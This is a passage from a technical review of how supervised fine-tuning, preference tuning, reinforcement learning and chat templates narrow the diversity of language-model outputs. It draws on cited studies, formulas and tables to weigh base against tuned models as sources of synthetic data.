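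A smaller experiment in the paper agrees better with the individual scores. On ten brainstorming prompts, tuned models clearly beat base models (d = 1.05), but preference-tuned models did not significantly beat SFT models (d = 0.15). The evidence for choosing tuned models over base models is therefore fairly strong for prose, but there is only weak evidence for choosing preference tuning over plain SFT.

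Meta's own tuned models are the exception. They scored below their base models in 10 of 12 comparisons on stories, mainly because the judge rated their stories as poor. The prompts may explain this. The tuned Llama 3.1 70B scored 69 for quality when it received instructions alone, and 36 when the prompt also contained two examples. Similarly, in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) found that the tuned version of Qwen 2.5 translated and summarised worse than its base version. They think this was probably because they used plain prompts without the chat template. A model's share of valid drafts therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a comparison that uses one format for both kinds of model may put either at a disadvantage.

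### Small models and the cost of a distinct program

Larger models had somewhat higher effective diversity per draft than smaller ones (d = 0.26 for programs and 0.53 for stories). But a small model takes less compute to run, so Shypula and colleagues also divided each model's share of valid, distinct programs by its number of parameters. They added models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families for this comparison. Smaller models were consistently more efficient by this measure, and those with as few as about 500 million parameters were often the most efficient.

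With only 32 drafts per task, a large model would have had difficulty scoring higher than a small one on distinct usable programs per parameter. A 70-billion-parameter model has 140 times as many parameters as a 500-million-parameter one, so it would need 140 times as many distinct programs to match its score. Even if all 32 of the large model's drafts were valid and different, the small model could match it with about one usable program for every four tasks.

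The efficiency figure also assumes that a small model keeps producing new programs at the same rate. If compute is proportional to parameters, the small model could write 4,480 drafts per task with the compute the large one uses for 32, but it might well stop producing new programs long before that. Shypula and colleagues leave open whether some kinds of model run out of new programs sooner than others, which also determines whether a base model can catch up with a tuned one.

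### What happens when sampling continues

A developer who can run every program automatically doesn't have to stop at 32 drafts. Broken drafts use up only the computing time needed to write and test them, so the developer can keep going until the dataset is large enough. If the tuned model can produce fewer distinct valid programs than the base model, the base model's total will eventually pass the tuned model's.

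Suppose that a share v of a model's drafts is valid and that these are spread evenly over M different programs. The expected number of distinct, valid programs after n drafts is

M × (1 − (1 − v/M)ⁿ)

In the invented example, 32 drafts would give about 6 items from a base model with 60 possible programs and about 13 from a tuned model with 16, almost exactly the results above. The base model would overtake the tuned model after roughly 92 drafts.

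But the tuned model could get its 13 items in another way. It might write one favourite program in 43% of all its drafts, fail in 20%, and write something new in the remaining 37%. In that case it never runs out, and the base model never catches up, because only 20% of the base model's drafts are valid at all. The expected numbers of distinct, valid programs are:

| Drafts | Base model, 60 programs | Tuned model, 16 programs | Tuned model, one favourite and many rare programs |
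|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6 | 13 | 13 |
| 128 | 21 | 16 | 48 |
| 256 | 34 | 16 | 96 |

After 32 drafts, the two tuned models have produced about the same number of distinct programs, but after 256, one has produced six times as many as the other. A count at 32 drafts is therefore not enough to determine which kind of model is the better source for a large dataset.

The pairwise score does not show which model will run out of new programs sooner, and may even mislead. For valid programs, it settles at 1 minus the collision probability, which depends mostly on the common programs. The tuned model with 16 programs would score about 0.94 and the one with a favourite about 0.71, although the second keeps producing new programs. So the finding that preference-tuned models produce more repeats among valid programs does not show that they run out of new ones sooner. They might produce their most common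 programs more often and still have just as many rare alternatives.

The number of programs that appear exactly once is a better clue. By the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, that number divided by the number of drafts is roughly the chance that the next draft will be both valid and new. After 32 drafts, about 5 programs would have appeared exactly once for the tuned model with 16 programs, 12 for the one with a favourite, and 6 for the base model. The estimate is good for the next few drafts but is of little use for the thousandth.

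Some evidence suggests that tuned models run out of new texts. *EPSVec* (2026) reports that as a tuned model wrote more film reviews, the proportion of unique openings fell quickly. In the newsgroup experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the tuned model had still not covered several groups after 500 messages. But neither result is a count of valid, distinct texts.

### Evidence from repeated attempts at one problem

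Research on reasoning has tested larger numbers of samples, using a program to check every answer. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so rare successes matter more as k grows. With 256 attempts, a model that has a 1% chance of solving each problem per attempt scores about 92%, while one that nearly always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest still scores 80%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the whole curve from 1 to 256 attempts and the difference from the base model at 256.

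Given enough attempts, base models sometimes overtake versions trained with reinforcement learning. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) summarises experiments by Yue and colleagues in which this happened. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026), a base model of 1.7 billion parameters solved 51.2% of problems within 256 attempts, while two versions tuned with reinforcement learning solved 48.3% and 47.5%.

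The same study found no such reversal with a 4-billion-parameter model. The tuned model reached 64.2% and the base model 63.3%. More than a fifth of the base model's attempts hit the length limit, compared with 1.2% of the tuned model's, so a longer limit might have changed the order. The same failure to stop spoiled GPT-3's training data in 2022, and it can still determine which model scores higher.

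In other studies the tuned model keeps its lead. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports about 73% on competitive programming after 256 attempts, against 57% to 59% for the SFT model it was trained from. *AuXSpec* (2026), on writing formal specifications for programs, found 96.3% against 85.7% after 256 attempts, though the gap had been 13.0 points at 128 attempts and narrowed to 10.6. Both studies started from an SFT model, so they provide less evidence about base models. Pass@k also measures only whether at least one attempt succeeds, while a dataset needs many different solutions.

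### What a decisive comparison would need

A better test would take the base and tuned versions of one model, give each the prompt format that suits it, and plot the number of valid, distinct texts against the total cost of generating and checking all drafts. It would need to run to thousands of drafts per prompt, or at least until the curves crossed or flattened.

The filter's compute needs and accuracy matter as much as the models. Running a short program takes almost no compute, but judging a story takes another call to a language model. Based on the telecommunications figures, a base model would need about 23 times as many drafts as the tuned one to produce the same number of usable items, and every draft would need checking. A filter's mistakes also harm the base model's data more. If a filter accepts every good draft and one in ten bad ones, 8 of every 28 accepted texts are bad for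 a base model with 20% good drafts, compared with 2 of every 82 for a tuned model with 80% good drafts.

The number of prompts also matters. A developer who has 50,000 different source documents and needs two or three questions about each will generate only a few texts per prompt, and Shypula and colleagues found tuned models ahead at that sample size. A base model may do better when a developer has only a handful of prompts and wants thousands of texts from each.

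## Why instruction tuning narrows what a model writes

A base model learns to continue text by a great many people, who differ in subject, style and skill. Its output is roughly a mixture of what those people would write:

p(text | prompt) = Σ p(author | prompt) × p(text | prompt, author)

Here "author" stands for any kind of source, from a textbook to a pupil's homework, and the sum runs over all of them. Sampling from the model works much as if it first picked an author and then continued in that author's manner, although it contains no list of authors. Its drafts therefore vary in topic and style, and many of them are bad. If 30% of the solutions that follow a certain kind of maths problem contain an error, a perfect predictor makes an error in 30% of its samples. A model that always solved the problem correctly would predict the next words less well, so pretraining does not favour the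 best answer. Errors can also build up over a long sample.

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) notes that early models, trained on unfiltered text from discordant sources, had incoherent personalities. This was a problem in conversation but useful for writing from many perspectives. Instruction tuning shifts the mix of authors a model imitates towards competent and helpful ones. This removes errors but also makes the remaining output less varied, as Shypula and colleagues found for valid programs.

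### Early evidence from summaries and stories

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared models after SFT with models after RLHF. The RLHF models generalised better to inputs unlike their training data, but their output was less varied. In summarisation, this was true both among several summaries of one text and across summaries of different texts, on measures of wording and of meaning. Skobelev and colleagues point out that the same study found no meaningful difference in instruction following. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) reported that SFT and reward-based tuning differ in their effects on the variety of next-token predictions and of finished outputs.

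Hamilton collected 4,374 stories from three tuned versions of GPT-3. The prompts told the model what kind of author to imitate, and varied the author's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation, as well as the audience and the type of story. The oldest model had only supervised fine-tuning. The second, text-davinci-003, also had RLHF, and the third, gpt-3.5-turbo, was tuned further for chat. A program that groups texts by topic found no coherent topic in most of the stories by the two older models. It found far more topics in the stories by gpt-3.5-turbo, which kept using names such as Amara, Rachel and Mary whichever author the prompt described.

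Hamilton blamed excessive alignment training for the repetition. The study only weakly supports this, because it included no base model and the program could also have failed to find topics in stories that were merely incoherent. The topics it found in the older models' stories were mostly common words such as "said" and "just". Text-davinci-003 had also already gone through RLHF, yet it resembled the older model more than the newer one.

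### Supervised fine-tuning on a narrow set of answers

A fine-tuning set usually pairs each request with one answer. The loss on each example is −log p(answer | request), so any probability the model gives to other answers raises the loss, even if those answers are just as good. Over many similar requests, the loss is lowest when the model's answers occur in the same proportions as those in the dataset.

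Suppose a base model spreads its stories evenly over ten settings. The fine-tuning set has 70% of its stories in a village and 10% in each of three others. If the model fits this set perfectly, it goes from 10 effective choices of setting to 1.9, even if every story in the set is excellent. Real sets can easily be this narrow, because a few people or models often write all the answers, as with Olmo 3's worked solutions.

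*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) splits the probability of an answer into two factors, the probability of its subject and the probability of the answer given that subject. Developers mostly want fine-tuning to change the second factor, which covers how the model writes about a subject, but ordinary SFT changes both.

Researchers compared the variety of stories written by base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. All the stories began "Once upon a time". A judge model labelled each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other attributes with one word each, and the researchers used the entropy of the labels to measure variety. Variety rose with size among the base models but generally fell with size among the tuned ones, so the gap was widest for the largest models. Asking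 for several different stories at once reduced the gap but did not close it.

Alibaba and Meta had also applied preference tuning to the released models, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of SFT. The researchers' own SFT runs are better evidence. In those runs, models that fitted the fine-tuning data more closely wrote less varied stories, and adding fine-tuning examples reduced variety further. This may also explain the effect of size, since a larger model can fit the same narrow data more closely. However, the entropy measure does not measure quality, and Springer and colleagues acknowledge that many of the base models' outputs were poor or off topic.

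If the data cause the narrowing, SFT on varied answers should make a repetitive model more varied. Skobelev and colleagues tested this by training their four small models further on human survey answers and, separately, on human-written programs. With enough examples, models that had been more repetitive than people did become more varied, while those that had been more varied than people became less so.

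They also proved a limit on how far the two can differ. If C is the collision probability, the chance that two samples are the same, then

|C(model) − C(target)| ≤ √KL(target‖model)

If a target has a collision probability of 0.3, or 3.3 effective choices, and the KL divergence is 0.01, the model's collision probability must lie between 0.2 and 0.4, or 5 and 2.5 effective choices. This limit is useless once the divergence reaches 1, which can easily happen with long answers because small differences at each token add up. With too little data, a model can end up either more or less varied than its target. SFT therefore has no built-in tendency to narrow a model's output, and a developer who can collect varied answers could avoid much of the loss of variety.

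### How preference tuning reweights the answers

Preference tuning can narrow a model's output even without a narrow set of example answers. In RLHF, the developer looks for a model π that earns a high average reward R without moving too far from a reference model π_ref. The reference is usually the model as it was after SFT. The quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y) R(y) − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

where y runs over all possible answers and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. At the best solution, R(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be the same for every answer. Otherwise, moving a little probability from an answer with a low value to one with a high value would improve the total. Solving for π gives

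π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this kind of tuning as an update of beliefs: the reference model supplies the prior probability of each answer, and the reward acts as evidence. DPO aims at the same solution.

The table shows the calculation for four possible answers with β = 0.25.

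| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1.0 | 54.6 | 21.8 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 24.5 | 7.4 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

The effective number of choices falls from 3.3 to 1.8. Some of this loss is desirable, because D was a poor answer. But B was nearly as good as A, and tuning reduces it from three-quarters as likely as A to only a third as likely.

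The loss is large here partly because the most likely answer also had the highest reward. With the rewards in reverse order, the effective number of choices would fall only to 3.0, and with a β of 0.5 it would rise to 3.9. How much preference tuning narrows a model therefore depends on whether raters tend to reward the answers the model already gave most often.

### Raters' preference for typical text

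Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters do exactly this. They call it typicality bias and relate it to findings in psychology that people like what is familiar and judge text that is easy to process to be truer and better. To model it, they add a term to the reward:

R(y) = R_true(y) + α × log π_ref(y)

R_true is how good the answer really is. The second term is higher for answers that the reference model finds likely, and α is the strength of the bias. In the formula for the best solution, this term becomes exp(α log π_ref(y)/β), which is π_ref(y) to the power α/β. The result is

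π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(R_true(y)/β)

An exponent above 1 makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones less likely, even when all the answers are equally good. The effect is much like applying a temperature below 1 to whole answers.

If A, B, C and D all had the same true reward and the raters were unbiased, tuning would leave their probabilities at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the raters were biased, with α equal to β, the exponent would be 2. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them gives 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03, which lowers the effective number of choices from 3.3 to 2.5. With the unequal rewards from the table, the same bias would lower it from 1.8 to 1.6.

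The main evidence for the bias comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher average log-probability per token got the higher helpfulness rating more often than chance. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. An advantage of one standard deviation in average log-probability raised the odds of being rated more helpful by 42% to 47%.

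A broader test gives weaker support. Five base models each assigned probabilities to the answers in 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. The preferred answer had the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the model and the dataset. But GPT-4, not people, chose the preferred answers in one of the datasets. The test also did not hold correctness constant, so the preferred answers may have been more probable because good answers are more predictable than bad ones.

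Even the HelpSteer result does not fully separate bias from quality. One of two equally correct answers can be clearer, and that answer may well be both more helpful and more likely under a base model. Some of the estimated bias could therefore be a sensible preference for good writing. This affects whether the raters are at fault, but it matters less for variety, because the reward favours typical text either way.

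The estimates of α also do not give the exponent for real answers, because the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the test used the average per token. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the formula gives an exponent of 6.7. If the bias applies to the average, the exponent for a 200-token answer is only about 1.03.

The effect could still be large. On the HelpSteer figures, if one of two equally good answers is more typical by one standard deviation, it gets about 0.35 more reward. With β = 0.1, tuning would then multiply its odds relative to the other answer by exp(0.35/0.1), or about 33. The evidence for the direction of the effect is good, but its size depends on β and on how closely the reward model reproduces the raters' taste.

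Zhang, Yu and colleagues conclude that even a perfect reward model and perfect training would not prevent mode collapse, because the preference data itself is biased. As a workaround, they propose verbalized sampling, which means prompting the model for several answers and the probability of each.

### Whether a KL penalty preserves variety

Without the KL penalty, a model maximizes reward by always giving the highest-reward answer. The penalty prevents this, but researchers disagree about how much variety it preserves.

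Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained one model to insert subtle errors into maths solutions and another to detect them. They added a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to both models' objectives, and they argue that this rules out mode collapse because the best solution to these objectives gives every possible output some probability. The formula for that solution supports their argument because the exponential of a finite reward is never zero. An output can therefore have zero probability after tuning only if it had zero probability before.

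GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the opposite conclusion from the same formula. For any two answers, Z cancels and leaves

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β)

The gap between the rewards is divided by β in the exponent, so a small gap can have an enormous effect when β is small. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, a gap of 0.1 makes one of two answers that were equally likely before tuning about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as probable as the other.

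Both arguments are correct under their own definitions of collapse. Juneja and colleagues define it as any answer becoming impossible, while GX-Chen and colleagues define it as any good answer failing to keep a high probability. In the example with four answers, A's reward is 1.0 and B's is 0.8. B appears in about one draft in 74 at β = 0.05, but in only about one in 10⁸⁷ at β = 0.001. Its probability is then still above zero, but nobody will ever see it. The second definition is therefore the relevant one for generating a dataset.

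The entropy bonus that Juneja and colleagues used increases variety more than this guarantee does. If the bonus has weight c, the best solution becomes proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/(β + c)) × exp(R(y)/(β + c)). The exponent on the reference is now below 1, whereas typicality bias raises it above 1, and the rewards have less influence. With c equal to β and equal rewards, the number of effective choices among the four answers would rise from 3.3 to 3.8.

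A larger β would also weaken the effect of the rewards, but it would keep the model closer to the reference, including its bad answers. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with two good answers. One has a reward of 0.75 and a reference probability of about 1.7%, and the other has a reward of 1.0 and a reference probability of about 0.26%. They are equally likely only at a β of about 0.13. A larger β makes the answer with the lower reward more common, and a smaller β does the reverse. With many good answers, no single β is likely to balance them all.

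*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) blames the penalty itself for giving too much weight to majority opinions. The reason is clearer when the penalty is written as two terms:

−β × KL(π‖π_ref) = β × entropy(π) + β × Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

The first term rewards variety, and the second rewards text that is likely under the reference model. The second term has the same form as typicality bias, which is why it and the bias combine in the exponent (β + α)/β. The paper proposes weighting the two terms separately. Dropping the second term would be risky, because gibberish that got a high reward would then be as likely as a good answer with the same reward.

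### When all correct answers earn the same reward

In maths and code, a program often gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. The exponential factor is then the same for all correct answers, so training does not change their relative probabilities, whatever the value of β. If one correct answer was 15 times as likely as another, it still is after training. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because training never makes the rarer answer more likely relative to the common one.

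The result is less discouraging for synthetic data. With a small β, the ideal tuned model behaves almost like the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out. Its correct answers would be exactly as varied as the reference model's, and the developer would not have to generate and discard the wrong ones.

In practice, training narrows a model's output more than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write either "1" or "2", with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs eventually produced only one of the numbers, usually "1", which was more likely before training. The formula cannot explain any run that settled on "2", because with equal rewards the ideal solution never favours the less likely answer. Something in the training process must have added to the imbalance.

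Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, identify a feedback loop that could do this. They consider a simplified model that chooses among whole answers and improves its average reward in small steps, with no KL penalty. Let aᵢ be the reward of answer i minus the current average reward. The ratio of two answers' probabilities then changes at the rate

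d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

The model learns only from answers it samples, so the expected update from each answer is weighted by that answer's probability. A common correct answer therefore gains probability faster than a rare one with the same reward.

Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and wrong answers, treated as a single option, make up the remaining 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2, and their pushes are 0.10 and 0.06. During training, the ratio between the two correct answers' probabilities grows from 1.7 to nearly 4 when the error rate reaches 1%, and to more than 9 when it reaches 0.1%.

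A KL penalty pulls the ratio back towards its original value, so Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable under this objective is too strong for training that includes one. A real language model also generates answers token by token, so training on one answer changes the probability of others. But the penalty is often weak, and developers stop training long before the model reaches the ideal solution, so a small early lead could well decide which correct answer the model keeps giving.

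### The effect of the chat template

How varied a tuned model's output is also depends on the prompt's format. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same instructions with and without the chat template, across nine tasks that included answering questions, completing stories and recommending books. Output was more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For one set of short stories, removing the template doubled the mean cosine distance between Llama 3 8B's versions, from 0.19 to 0.38. When the researchers requested 1,024 random news items, the plain prompt produced sport, health and politics, while the templated one produced mostly science.

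One explanation is that the template appears in almost every fine-tuning example but hardly ever in pretraining, so the model learns what should follow it almost entirely from the narrow tuning data. Without the template, the prompt looks more like ordinary text, and more of the base model's behaviour returns. The exact markers seem to matter less than the layout of a conversation. Replacing them with meaningless ones increased variety only a little, and plain labels for the user and the assistant still reduced variety compared with the bare instruction. The entropy of the next-token probabilities over the first 50 tokens was also lower with the template, so the model had fewer likely ways to continue.

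The extra variety may include worse text. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the usual template, then tested it with and without that template. On grade-school maths, it scored 39% with the template and 24% without it, slightly below the base model's 26%. On a test of following precise instructions, removing the template lowered its score from 31% to 16%, again slightly below the base model. On programming, however, it did better without the template, scoring 30% rather than 16%.

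Yun and colleagues also fine-tuned the same base model on the same kind of data without a template, then prompted it without one, which separates the effect of the template from that of a mismatch between training and use. This model scored 44% on the maths problems and 31% on following instructions, at least as good as the templated model on both, but only 13% on programming. Its answers were more varied than the templated model's on every task except book recommendations, eight of the nine. This is one small model, and the diversity scores did not exclude bad answers, but the result suggests that developers could avoid some of the narrowing by fine-tuning without a chat template. Someone using an existing tuned model has a harder choice, because removing the template also removes some of the ability that tuning added.

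## Which stages of tuning remove variety, and how tuning can keep it

Developers usually tune a model in several stages and release only the last version, so comparing that version with the base model can't show which stage removed the variety. For Olmo 3, Ai2 also published the versions in between. Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety in the outputs of 13 of these models, all with 7 billion parameters.

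The models form three lines that start from the same base model. The reasoning and chat models both went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, but on different data, and the chat models answer without reasoning first. The six models in the third line had only reinforcement learning, with rewards for maths, code, following instructions or general tasks.

The researchers used 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths, stories and contested questions, most with about 500 prompts. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from every model at a temperature of 0.6. They removed the step-by-step reasoning before comparing answers, so the results don't measure how varied the reasoning was.

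### Losses at each stage

The table shows the change in mean cosine distance at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Chat | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Both full tuning lines lost almost two-thirds of the base model's variety of meaning. By the Vendi score, 16 answers from the base model were equivalent to about 3.4 completely different ones, and 16 from the final models to about 1.8. The reasoning model's stories were closer in meaning than the base model's (a mean cosine distance of 0.20 against 0.54), but their phrasing was far more varied (an EAD of 0.80 against 0.23).

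The chat line's loss of 38% at SFT is the net result of two rounds of SFT. Ai2 started that line from the reasoning line's SFT checkpoint, which had only 38% of the base model's variety left, and further SFT on the chat data raised this to 62%. Some of the increase came from mistakes, since accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 92% to 73%. But correct answers became more varied too, by 63% to 116% on the three maths tasks.

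Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Two models wrote all the worked solutions used to train the reasoning line, while the chat data came from a wider range of sources. They recommend drawing SFT data from many different models. Their explanation is plausible, but the two datasets also differed in content and format, and nobody trained the same model on data from one, two and ten teachers.

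On average, DPO removed much more variety from the chat line than from the reasoning line, probably because the reasoning line already had little left. Results differed widely between tasks. On GSM8K, DPO raised the chat model's variety by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then cut it by 37.

The study covers only the Olmo 3 family, but there is some evidence from its predecessor, OLMo 2. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 after each stage, using ten answers per prompt and measuring how improbable each answer was under a model given the others. Variety fell at every stage (SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning) on both sets of prompts. SFT and DPO therefore reduced variety on average in both families, but reinforcement learning, which reduced it in OLMo 2, slightly raised it in Olmo 3's reasoning line.

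The shared temperature probably makes the losses of variety look a little too small. Ai2 recommends a temperature of 1.0 for the base model, and the model's answers were about 11% less varied at 0.6 than at 1.0.

### Reinforcement learning without the other stages

The six models tuned only with reinforcement learning kept most of their variety, but most of them also improved very little. On GSM8K they got between 50% and 61% of problems right at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for the final chat model and 93% for the final reasoning model. A judge model chose their stories over the base model's only about half the time. They may have kept much of their variety because this training changed them very little.

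The exception is a code model that Ai2 trained for longer. It solved 66.5% of HumanEval, a set of 164 Python exercises, on the first attempt, while the base model solved 1.6%. Its programs were also slightly more varied overall, with a mean cosine distance of 0.439 against the base model's 0.411. But among its correct programs the distance was only 0.071, lower than the chat model's 0.091, so most of its apparent variety came from programs that failed.

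Karouzos and colleagues suggest that leaving out the KL penalty helps reinforcement learning restore variety. They did no matching run with the penalty, so their results can't test this. In theory, training without a penalty should eventually reduce a model's variety further, and these runs may have stopped long before that point.

### Errors removed and correct answers lost

Losing variety is desirable when the lost answers are wrong. To find out how much of the loss was of this kind, Karouzos and colleagues calculated the mean cosine distance twice, once for all 16 answers and once for only the correct ones. If tuning only removed errors, the second figure would stay the same.

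The table compares the base model with the final chat model. The last column is the fall in distance between correct answers divided by the fall between all answers, so a high percentage means that most of the narrowing remains when only correct answers are counted.

| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Chat, all | Chat, correct | Real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
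| Harder algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| Harder geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MBPP (short Python tasks) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval (Python exercises) | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's summary gives similar figures for five of the six tasks: 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for maths, and less than 10% for HumanEval. For MBPP it gives 38%, but the figure calculated from both final models' scores is more than 60%.

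The low figure for HumanEval is weak evidence because the base model solved only 14% of the exercises, or about 23, even with 16 attempts at each. Its figure for correct programs therefore rests on those few exercises, which were probably easy, while the chat model's figure covers nearly all the exercises. Other tasks have the same problem to a lesser degree.

The base model also had little variety to lose on maths. Its correct solutions to a GSM8K problem had a Vendi score of only about 1.7, meaning they were about as varied as 1.7 completely different solutions. The tuned models scored between 1.3 and 1.6. A developer who wants varied maths data would probably gain more from new problems than from extra solutions to the old ones.

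Stories can't be sorted into correct and incorrect. In story writing, the final chat and reasoning models kept only 37% of the base model's variety, but a judge model chose their stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. On questions about contested values, they kept 22%. That loss is harder to justify as quality control, because people can reasonably give different answers.

Karouzos and colleagues also checked whether step-by-step reasoning itself caused the narrowing, by making the reasoning models answer without it. They conclude that this restored no variety, which is true for most tasks but not for summaries of Reddit posts. Without reasoning, the final model's mean cosine distance on those summaries doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse. A judge preferred them to the reference summary 12.5% of the time, compared with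 38.2% with reasoning.

### Voting and repeated sampling

Some developers sample several answers to a problem and keep the most common one. On GSM8K, this raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but the reasoning model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. The reasoning model could not have gained much, because its accuracy was already high.

A fairer comparison is between two models that each got about 49% of algebra problems right at the first attempt. One was a reasoning model made to answer directly, and the other had been tuned only with reinforcement learning on maths. Voting raised accuracy by 7 points for the first model and 15 for the second, whose correct answers were twice as varied.

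Karouzos and colleagues attribute the larger gain to variety among the correct answers, but variety among the wrong answers matters more for voting. Voting counts only the final result, so two correct solutions by different methods count the same as two copies of one. If a model is right 40% of the time, the right answer usually wins when the wrong ones are scattered over many numbers and usually loses when they all agree. The second algebra model was also more varied over all its answers, which may be the real reason it gained more.

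A developer making synthetic data can use voting to label problems that have no known answer. If a tuned model makes the same mistake every time, voting will produce wrong labels with high agreement. On a set of questions built around common misconceptions, voting lowered the reasoning model's score from 8.6% to 6.9%.

When a program can check every attempt, a slightly less accurate model with more varied output can solve more exercises over repeated attempts. On HumanEval, the reasoning model solved 87.7% of exercises at the first attempt and the chat model solved 81.2%. After 16 attempts, the reasoning model had solved 95.7% and the chat model 98.2%.

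### Fine-tuning towards a varied target

The chat line partly recovered, which suggests that SFT can make a model's output more varied when the data are varied enough. Skobelev and colleagues tested this with the collision ratio, which is above 1 when a model is more repetitive than its target.

They also worked out where a ratio other than 1 comes from. Imagine fine-tuning the same model many times on different samples of the data. Let p be the target's probabilities, and let b be the difference between the average fitted model and p. The expected ratio is then

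E[R] = 1 + (variance + ‖b‖² + 2 p·b) / C(p)

The variance measures how much the fitted models differ from one another, ‖b‖² is the sum of the squared errors in b, and C(p) is the target's collision probability. The variance and ‖b‖² can only make a model more repetitive. The last term, p·b, is the sum of the errors, each weighted by the target's probability for that option. If the model gives too little probability to the most common options, this term is negative and can make the model more varied than its target.

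For example, suppose people choose each of two answers equally often. Half of the training runs give a model with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other half give the reverse. The average across runs matches people's choices exactly, so b is zero, but two answers from the same model match 58% of the time instead of 50%, a ratio of 1.16. If people split 70 to 30 and every model splits evenly, the ratio is 0.86.

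To test the formula, Skobelev and colleagues trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages whose probabilities they knew exactly. Models that started from random parameters were too varied with the least data and too repetitive over most of the range of dataset sizes. Models that started with a strong preference for a few common tokens were far too repetitive at first, with a ratio of about 4.5 after 500 examples. Small datasets can therefore reduce a model's variety even if the data are varied.

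The survey experiment showed the same danger in real models. Each prompt gave a person's age, sex, region and education, then a question from one of three large social surveys and its possible answers. One of the four models, Qwen3.5-2B, began with a ratio of 0.99 on the American General Social Survey, almost exactly the human level. Early in fine-tuning its ratio rose to 2.22, which means its effective number of choices was less than half that of people. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, all four models had median ratios within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

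The model came closer to people in which answers it gave, as well as in how varied they were. The typical gap between its answer probabilities and people's fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

For programs, the researchers used CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming problems. They measured the similarity of two programs by counting the edits needed to turn one's structure into the other's. The table shows median ratios for the same problems before and after fine-tuning, and the share of programs that were syntactically valid Python.

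| Model | Ratio before | Ratio after | Valid syntax before | Valid syntax after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 | 94.8% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43.1% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 13.5% | 89.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99.0% | 91.5% |

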